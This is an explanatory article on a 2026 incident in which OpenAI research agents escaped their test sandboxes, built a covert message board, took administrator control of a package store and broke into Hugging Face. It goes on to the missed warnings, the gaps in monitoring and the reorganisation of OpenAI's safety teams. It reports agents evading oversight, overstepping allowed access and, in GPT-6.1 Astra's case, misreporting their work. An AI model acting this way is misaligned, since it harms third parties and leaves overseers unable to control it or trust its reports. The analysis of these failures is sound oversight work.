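| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to ExploitGym, but the test continues |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the package store |
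| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 system card |
| 10 July | Wired reports that Heidecke told staff that week he was leaving |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
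| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| End of July | Heidecke's last day, according to one newsletter |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Some press accounts, including CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, date the start of the affair to May. According to the primary reports, agents first got unauthorised internet access that month, during training. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package store, which wiped the message board and closed some of the known routes out, but agents in the new tests found others. The Hugging Face break-in took place from 11 to 13 July.

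Agents had also used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, with login tokens that people had accidentally published. OpenAI found no evidence linking that episode to the July break-in. But the two periods are connected through training, since the research model was being trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded it for probing its surroundings, and that it did so more often as the run went on.

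#### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and realised that agents were using the package store to communicate, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test.

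The warning of 5 July was the most serious, because responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand how much communication between agents mattered. Some of their own responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

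Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in itself. When it disclosed the incident on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The alert three days later concerned agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which were not involved in the break-in. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies worked out that they were looking at the same incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI took a week to find out. It might have taken longer if the agents had not separately attacked OpenAI's own network.

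OpenAI already had monitors reading models' chains of thought in many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not cover these tests. The company says its August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But by August OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and knew what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence about what its early July monitors would have caught.

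OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default had been to let the activity continue. OpenAI also reduced its research systems' internet access, moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

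### Had the research model reached Critical?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity. To rule out Critical, the level at which a model can attack well-defended systems without human help, staff had Sol search for flaws in widely used software such as browsers. Sol worked for days and found some promising flaws but never produced a complete attack. Two days before the break-in began, OpenAI published its conclusion that the model was below Critical.

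*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three critics who thought the research model had probably reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different kinds of attack and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

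Johnson also thought it unclear whether the flaws at Hugging Face qualified under one version of the threshold, which requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The other version seems a better fit. It covers new kinds of attack on a hardened target when the model has only a goal. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's technical report describes such agents as able to "successfully attack hardened production environments".

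The best counter-argument is probably that hundreds of agents did this together, helped by passwords people had left online. A rating applies to a model, and it isn't obvious that it should cover what hundreds of copies achieve as a group. Still, OpenAI's policy is to test models with the best tools available, and a real attacker could run many copies too.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. A spokesperson promised a thorough review, and on 28 July the company said it would take the results to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework. In its August reports, OpenAI did not say whether the research model had reached Critical, only that a later group of models, the Astra class, "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

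A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt development. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped training and using the research model and others derived from it. For those models, this met much of the requirement, though OpenAI did not concede that the requirement applied.

Johnson raised a second possible breach. In February, OpenAI had argued that its policy required safeguards against misalignment during internal use only for models that could act alone for long periods. Johnson said the research model plainly could, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could reply that the requirement concerns large-scale use and that only a few employees had access to this model. But the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, and the policy makes little sense if "large-scale" refers only to the number of people using a model.

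### Heidecke's share of the responsibility

The break-in can't have caused Heidecke's departure. Zeff reported that in the week ending Friday 10 July, Heidecke told staff he was leaving. The break-in began on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't discover its role until 20 July.

The warnings of May, June and early July came before his announcement, so they could in principle have influenced it or the reorganisation that preceded it. Neither Zeff nor The Next Web mentions them as a reason. Fortune (2026) later listed his exit among several at the company and linked it to the incident only by timing.

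His last day is less certain. The newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* puts it at the end of July, but OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed a date. If the newsletter is right, he was still an employee when the company disclosed the break-in. He may no longer have been running the group, since the memo announcing the reorganisation had already named Saachi Jain as the group's interim head.

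Several teams probably shared responsibility for the failure itself. ExploitGym appears in the Preparedness Framework section of the GPT-5.6 card, so Heidecke's group probably wanted the results, but OpenAI has not said who ran the July tests. The sandboxes were part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, security staff handled the alerts, and researchers trained the model.

The hardest question for Safety Systems is why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during a test of dangerous abilities with the usual safeguards off. Building monitors was part of the group's work, though someone else may have decided where to use them. OpenAI has not said which team noticed the message board in May, and the outside investigators could not determine which because their work did not cover the events in training or the company's response. If it was one of Heidecke's teams, his group had the earliest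 warning and failed to get it to the people who could act on it.

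## Heidecke's departure and what was said about it

Heidecke's departure became public on Friday 10 July 2026, the same week he told staff. Zeff, who broke the news, had also seen a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, about a reorganisation of the safety teams.

### What Chen told staff and the press

Chen wrote that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, in her role as vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under her. The Next Web reported that the company was looking for a permanent replacement.

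Chen gave speed as the reason, writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which left the company with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". A safety team that needed six weeks to test a finished model could wait for each one to arrive if releases were six months apart. If they were six weeks apart, the next model would be ready as soon as the tests on the last one ended, so any problem that took time to fix would delay a launch. The team would then have to start while the model was still in training, which would require the cooperation of the researchers training it.

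The parts of the memo that Zeff quotes do not blame Heidecke for the coordination problems. Chen thanked him in a separate statement to Wired: "We're grateful for Johannes' contributions to OpenAI." He did not mention any particular contribution, and said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Chen thanked Heidecke in similar terms in Business Insider's report of 13 July. A spokesperson added that staff needed to understand what a model could do to make the right safety decisions, and the possible effects on safety to make the right research decisions.

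### Heidecke's own account

Heidecke has given no public reason for leaving, as far as press reports show. Three days after the news broke, Business Insider noted that he had made no public statement, and the press does not seem to have reported a statement or a new job since.

OpenAI gave the nearest thing to an explanation, telling Business Insider that Heidecke decided to leave while the company was bringing safety work closer to the rest of its research. It did not say that he left because of this reorganisation or that he objected to it.

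His silence is hard to interpret. Lilian Weng praised OpenAI when she left in 2024, and Andrea Vallone left in late 2025 without publicly criticising it. Someone might leave without comment because they are content, or because they have a grievance and good reasons to keep it private.

### Mistakes in the coverage

The memo that Zeff describes was Chen's, and Zeff does not say how Heidecke told his colleagues he was leaving. Engadget, however, wrote that Heidecke told staff "in a memo seen by Wired", which could make it seem that he explained himself in writing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), another summary of the same story, distinguishes Chen's memo from Heidecke's announcement. The post of head of Safety Systems survived one level further down, although Engadget told readers that an executive in charge of both research and safety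 would replace it.

A departure date of 24 July also circulated, but it was probably someone else's. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on that day. The article went online on 9 July in Taipei, when it was still 8 July in San Francisco, two days before Wired's story. Chang does not name the executive in the summary. The best fit is Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of Mission Alignment, who had told colleagues that week that he was leaving after nine years. Another possibility is Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety work at OpenAI and left in July.

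Journalists used "safety chief" and "head of safety" loosely. Gizmodo opened its report on Heidecke by joking that the head of safety had surely just left, but Achiam, who had resigned four days earlier, had not held that post.

The Next Web made two smaller errors that affect how the exit looks. It said Chen thanked Heidecke in his note to employees, but Zeff attributes the thanks to the statement for Wired, so it isn't clear that Chen thanked Heidecke in front of his colleagues. It also said the reorganisation came after the exit, while Zeff reports that it came before.

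Later summaries made the dates even less clear. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed the head of safety among people who seemed to have left in the same week as two August departures. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, put Heidecke's exit "just a few weeks" before OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack, but the gap was a week and a half.

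### Who else left that summer

Heidecke was one of at least seven senior people whose departures from OpenAI became public in July and the first half of August.

| Person | Position | When the exit became known | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | Week of 6 July | No single reason; he had considered it for a long time |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of AGI deployment | 9 July | Chronic illness |
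| Johannes Heidecke | Head of Safety Systems | 10 July | None from him |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams | Left in July | None reported |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | 10 August | None reported |
| Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | 11 August | To "start something new" |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | By 14 August | None from her; OpenAI cited a change in its business |

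Simo gave the most specific reason for stepping down. In a post quoted by Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026), she wrote that she had gone on leave three months earlier when an illness she had lived with for seven years became much worse, and that recovery would take longer than she had expected. She stayed on as a part-time adviser.

Achiam wrote on X that no particular event had prompted him to leave. He thought the world had realized what was coming, and that it had become feasible to pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a leading AI company. Platformer had reported the closure of his Mission Alignment team a few months earlier, but he did not give that as a reason.

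Bakalar had been at OpenAI for less than a year and left without an announcement. The Financial Times broke the news.

Agarwal's exit got the least attention relative to its importance, with only one sentence in Axios. In 2025 she had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that judged OpenAI's safety evidence. She left in the same month as Heidecke, whose group produced much of that evidence.

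### A change of management before the stock listing?

OpenAI was preparing a public share offering that summer that Forlini reported could value the company at more than $1 trillion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) had already described Heidecke's exit as part of a larger leadership shake-up. By August, Axios was reporting that the recent changes had more to do with strategy than with the industry's usual turnover. One of its sources said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

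This explanation fits Dresser best. She ran sales, she had been in the job less than a year, and OpenAI named her successor at once. Fortune (2026) identifies him as Dali Rajic, a former president of the security company Wiz. Brockman wrote that the way OpenAI deployed its technology was changing quickly and that Rajic would turn what Dresser's team had learnt into "repeatable execution".

It fits Heidecke much less well. He worked under Chen, on the research side, while the duties Zeff lists for Brockman were product and go-to-market strategy (how the company sells what it makes). Chen gave training speed as the reason for the safety reorganisation and, in the passages Zeff quotes, did not mention investors. Jain's interim title also suggests that OpenAI had no permanent successor ready, though it might have had one if it had planned to replace Heidecke. Axios itself discussed the exits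 from safety and alignment separately, later in the same article.

Another source told Axios that people saw the departures as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The quoted remark doesn't include any names, but it comes shortly after a list that includes the head of safety, so a reader could easily apply it to Heidecke. The list also includes Simo, who left because she was ill. An anonymous judgement on a whole group is poor evidence about Heidecke's work, particularly when the source may have had an interest in presenting the exits as good management.

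The planned listing may have mattered for a more ordinary, financial reason. Forlini reports that OpenAI had recently bought back shares from employees, and two former employees told Fortune that many people, including some who were not leaders, made about $10 million each. That much money makes it easier to leave a job for any reason. Forlini does not say whether Heidecke sold shares.

### Another in a run of safety exits?

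Most commentators first explained Heidecke's departure by pointing to turnover in the role. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator cited by Business Insider, suggested that the job was cursed, a reference to Harry Potter.

Business Insider listed eight leaders who had left OpenAI's safety-focused teams since May 2024, about one every three months. What they said on leaving varied a great deal:

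- Ilya Sutskever called OpenAI's progress miraculous and founded a company devoted to safe superintelligence.
- Jan Leike made his complaint about "shiny products" and said that his disagreement with the leadership had reached breaking point.
- Miles Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for what was coming, and nor was the world.
- Weng praised the company's work on models that were both capable and responsible.
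- Vallone made no public criticism.
- Aleksander Mądry, a former head of Preparedness, left OpenAI in May 2026.
- Achiam said there was no specific cause.
- Heidecke said nothing.

In these statements, only Leike directly accuses OpenAI of neglecting safety, while Brundage warns about the whole field. The people listed also held quite different jobs, from planning for superintelligence to writing rules for conversations about suicide. Mądry had been out of safety leadership for almost two years when he left.

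Turnover in Heidecke's own post was slower than the jokes imply. Weng set up Safety Systems after March 2023, and she and Heidecke were its only two heads until July 2026, an average of about 20 months each. Dresser and Bakalar each lasted less than a year. Barret Zoph, who led sales to businesses, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and left again five months later.

It's also hard to say whether safety leaders were leaving faster than other leaders. Between April and mid-August 2026, Forlini, Axios and Fortune together named eleven departing leaders, four of them from safety or ethics. That share seems high, since safety was a small part of OpenAI. But reporters are more likely to write about a departing head of ethics than about an equally senior finance manager, so the published exits aren't a fair sample. A proper comparison would need the total number of leaders in each part of the company.

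Whatever caused the run of exits, each one took away someone who knew why a rule or a test existed, and the people who remained had to rebuild working relationships with a new manager. But other people's departures don't show why Heidecke left. Gizmodo considered whether the talk of coordination was an excuse for cutting safety procedures to release products sooner, but wrote that there was "no actual direct evidence" for this. More generously, it suggested that the industry was still young, and that the points where safety checks were needed kept moving as OpenAI worked out how to build its products.

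### A consequence of the merger?

The merger with research is the best-supported explanation for Heidecke's departure, mainly because of the timing. Zeff reported that the exit followed the reorganisation, and OpenAI said that Heidecke made his decision during the integration. The change also put Glaese between the head of Safety Systems and Chen. Many managers would consider leaving if a company put a new boss above them, even if they agreed with the reasons.

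The order of the two decisions is less clear than the headlines suggested. Chen's memo named Jain as interim head, so Chen already knew when he wrote it that Heidecke was giving up the post. Heidecke may have heard the plan in private and decided not to stay. He may equally have told Chen first that he wanted to leave, which would have given OpenAI a convenient time to finish a merger already under way. The phrase "during the integration" is consistent with either account.

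Telling them apart would require knowing when Heidecke first learnt that Glaese would take over the safety teams, and whether OpenAI had offered him a role under her or considered him for her job. Neither he nor the company has said.

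## Whether placing safety under research weakens it

After Heidecke left, his successor took over a group inside the research organisation. Chen's July memo presented this arrangement as a way to involve safety staff earlier. The usual worry about such mergers is that the people who check a model end up working for the people who want to release it.

### Who settled disagreements

The March 2026 change probably mattered more for safety's independence than the July one. Until March, a disagreement between the head of Safety Systems and Chen could go to Altman, who was above them both. Afterwards, Chen oversaw both research and safety. Glaese, who came between Chen and the safety teams in July, may have been well placed to press safety concerns with him, or she may simply have been one more person who could stop a warning from reaching him.

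Safety Systems wasn't independent under Altman either, because a chief executive also answers for revenue and release dates. But he has to deal with the lawsuits and regulators that follow a bad launch, so he has more reasons than a chief research officer to delay a release.

OpenAI released models with known safety problems both before and after March. In February, when Altman oversaw safety, it released GPT-5.3-Codex with six known jailbreaks still open. In July, when Chen oversaw it, the company released GPT-5.6 even though its own tests showed that the model took unrequested actions more often than its predecessor. Two launches are a small sample, but they give no sign that Altman's oversight had made OpenAI more willing to hold a model back.

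### Earlier involvement or more power to delay

A safety team that first sees a finished model can add filters, restrict access or ask for a delay, but the training that shaped the model's behavior is over. Some of OpenAI's worst failures began in training. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 came partly from a new score used in its reinforcement learning. The research model that caused most of the Hugging Face damage had been rewarded in one training run for probing its surroundings. Safety staff working alongside the trainers might have caught either problem before the model was finished.

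Separate teams can also lose information. TNW, in an article largely critical of OpenAI's changes, conceded that a central risk team can become a place where warnings go "to be filed rather than acted on". One team discovered the agents' message board in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, but the discovery never reached the people leading the July response. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

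One argument for keeping safety independent of research is that the head of research has a stake in launching on time. If a launch slips by a month, he has a late model and a team waiting to move on. Even if he never overrules anyone, safety staff who see that certain objections never get anywhere may stop raising them, and nobody outside would know that there had been anything to object to. The US Congress set a precedent for separating such roles in 1974, when it voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it.

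Safety tests can also become less reliable. If the people who train a model work closely with those who test it, they may end up training it to pass the tests, and its scores will improve more than its behaviour. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, raised this problem in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond the tests that had exposed the fault.

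The two arguments concern different quantities, as a simplified calculation shows. Let p be the probability that a launch causes serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and D the cost of delaying the launch to fix the problem. Delay is worthwhile when

p × H > D, or equivalently p > D / H

Suppose the harm a model could do (H) is 50 times the harm of delaying it (D). A neutral decision-maker would delay any model with more than a 2 per cent risk of causing that harm. A manager who is also responsible for research progress might give delay twice as much weight, and would then delay only models with a risk above 4 per cent. If a model finished training with a risk of 3 per cent, the neutral decision-maker would delay it and the research manager would launch it. But if safety staff worked on the model from the start and reduced the risk to 1 per cent, both would launch it, and it would be safer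 than some models the neutral decision-maker would approve.

Placing safety under research helps if early safety work lowers a model's risk by more than the conflict of interest raises the manager's tolerance for risk. The conflict matters most for borderline models, since even a manager with the conflict would stop a model with a 30 per cent risk. It could also affect the risk estimate, because the people who produce the estimate work for the manager who wants to launch.

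In principle, OpenAI could involve safety staff early in research and still have an independent check, since neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's safety committee reports to Glaese. But OpenAI's leadership can overrule the advisory group, and both bodies depend on Safety Systems for much of their evidence.

### What departing staff said

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the culture and thought new rules would not be enough to fix it.

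He mainly criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures. This hardly answers him, because he was criticising the practice of improving safeguards after each failure.

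Robinson joined OpenAI in about the spring of 2023, more than a year before Heidecke's tenure began, and stayed throughout it. His criticism therefore covers years when the safety teams were separate from research as well as the months under Chen. If he is right, the problem predated the merger, and keeping Safety Systems separate had not prevented it. His account also affects how far to trust OpenAI's system cards, because he was in charge of writing a dozen reports, presumably these cards, and thought the company was moving too fast.

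Robinson's remedy gives some support to the case for an independent safety team. He wanted AI laboratories to resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, where several safeguards have to fail before a human error can cause a disaster. Extra safeguards help most when they fail independently. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of problems, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If the second team trusts the first team's results, 10 per cent still get through. Two safety teams under the same manager, using the same tests, could easily miss the same problems.

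Three other employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, described a more open company. All three worked on safety and alignment, and OpenAI dismissed them around the time Robinson's essay appeared. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they wrote that until they were dismissed, staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on outside experts. Wang had returned to OpenAI in 2025, so her experience covers part of Heidecke's tenure. The three also mentioned a petition, Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

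This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the independence argument, because Chen had overseen safety for about half a year by then and the three do not complain that this arrangement had silenced them. They had a motive to stress the company's openness, since they were arguing that they had followed its norms, but they also had little reason to flatter an employer that had just fired them.

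NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the fired employees accused OpenAI of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. The employees worried about the effect of the dismissals on colleagues who no longer knew what was allowed. Even if OpenAI is right, an abrupt dismissal can discourage other people from speaking up, wherever their team sits in the company.

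### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. One of the newspaper's sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough, although it is unclear from CTech's summary whether the source meant focused on safety or on competitors.

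OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, the work continues and different people lead different subjects. The remaining dispute is whether several subject leaders with the same boss amount to a team. TNW objected that no single team had the whole picture any more. Jain could still have it if all the subject leaders reported to her, but she also ran the rest of Safety Systems and would have less time for catastrophic risk than a dedicated head.

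OpenAI had also divided the work in 2025, under Heidecke. It still gave both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 a High rating in biology while Preparedness had no dedicated head, so dividing the work evidently did not prevent cautious ratings.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. By 11 September the company had launched it as GPT-6 Astra. The rating shows that someone could still deliver unwelcome news about a model's abilities with safety under research. Whether the new safeguards justified the release is a separate judgement, and pressure from research would be most likely to affect that one.

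The spokesperson's statement is also the earliest sign that Jain's appointment had become permanent. Chen's memo had made her interim head in July, but the spokesperson called her "our head of safety". By 28 September both the Associated Press and The Wall Street Journal were calling her head of safety systems, without "interim". OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the change. It probably happened before 18 August, but the spokesperson may have left out "interim" for brevity, so 28 September is a safer latest date.

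### The pauses and the cancelled launch

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

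A broader pause followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. At the time, OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It resumed after 11 days, which is quick if the problem was serious, but plausible if most of the work was closing off network access.

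These pauses give some support to placing safety under research. Delaying a launch, the power critics fear safety staff will lose, does not protect against a model that is dangerous during training. Stopping a training run requires the cooperation of the people who control it, and a research chief who is also responsible for safety can order them to stop.

The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is a more direct test. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October launch after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Jain told the newspaper that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

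GPT-5.6 had much the same tendency to overstep as GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI launched it. Less than three months later, after the merger, OpenAI cancelled Astra's launch partly because of that tendency. Jain said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", so it appears to have been a borderline case, where a research manager's conflict of interest is likely to matter most. If the merger had made OpenAI more tolerant of risk, it would probably have launched Astra.

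There are two reasons to be careful with that comparison. First, GPT-6.1 Astra had also become more deceptive, and OpenAI may have found the model's overstepping more serious. Second, OpenAI may have lost relatively little by cancelling it. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also short of computing power that September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by holding back another model. In the earlier calculation, D was small, so even a manager in a hurry might have chosen to wait.

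### New rules for training

OpenAI also changed what it requires of its researchers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this standard as something to work towards, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

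The November document sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without internet access, and the job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

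The new rules apply much earlier than most of those in the Preparedness Framework, which fits Chen's stated reason for the merger. The automatic shutdown is fairly safe from pressure, because nobody has to decide whether to use it. The reviews are more exposed to it. A reviewer who works for Chen faces the same conflict that a safety team used to face, but at three stages instead of one. However, each decision is smaller, and a problem found early is easier to fix.

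### Several changes at once

Too much else happened in the same few months to tell whether the merger made OpenAI more cautious that autumn or whether OpenAI became more cautious in spite of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March | Chen takes over the safety teams | Structure |
| 26 June | News that the US government has asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | Outside pressure |
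| 10 July | News that Glaese will oversee safety under Chen | Structure |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in | Outside pressure |
| End of July | OpenAI divides the Preparedness work by subject | Structure |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first training pause | Conduct |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical | Stronger models |
| 20 September | A broader pause begins | Conduct |
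| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Conduct |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its three-stage safeguards | Conduct |

The break-in alone could explain most of what OpenAI did next. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has good reason to cut off their internet access, whoever its head of safety reports to. Stronger models would also have led to more safeguards, since the Preparedness Framework requires them at the Critical level under any management structure.

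Outside pressure began before the merger. Two weeks before Heidecke's departure became public, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. By September the pressure was much stronger. Former researchers had issued widely read warnings, employees had resigned, and Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies. Beaumont described the cancelled launch as part of an industry-wide push to slow down. OpenAI's reorganisation can't explain caution at other companies, so at least part of OpenAI's caution probably had other causes.

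The same difficulty applies to evidence against the merger. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and it had caused harm, critics would have blamed the new structure, but competition from Anthropic or the planned share offering could have led OpenAI to release it even without the merger.

To isolate the effect of the merger, a researcher would need to know how often safety staff asked for a delay, and how often they got one, before March, between March and July, and after July. Counting only the launches that OpenAI cancelled would miss the objections that staff dropped or never raised. The minutes of the Safety Advisory Group might contain some of this information, but OpenAI does not publish them.

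Outside evaluators could see some of these disagreements if they worked inside the company. On 12 September Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep that promise and feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit what outsiders could see. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its commitment.
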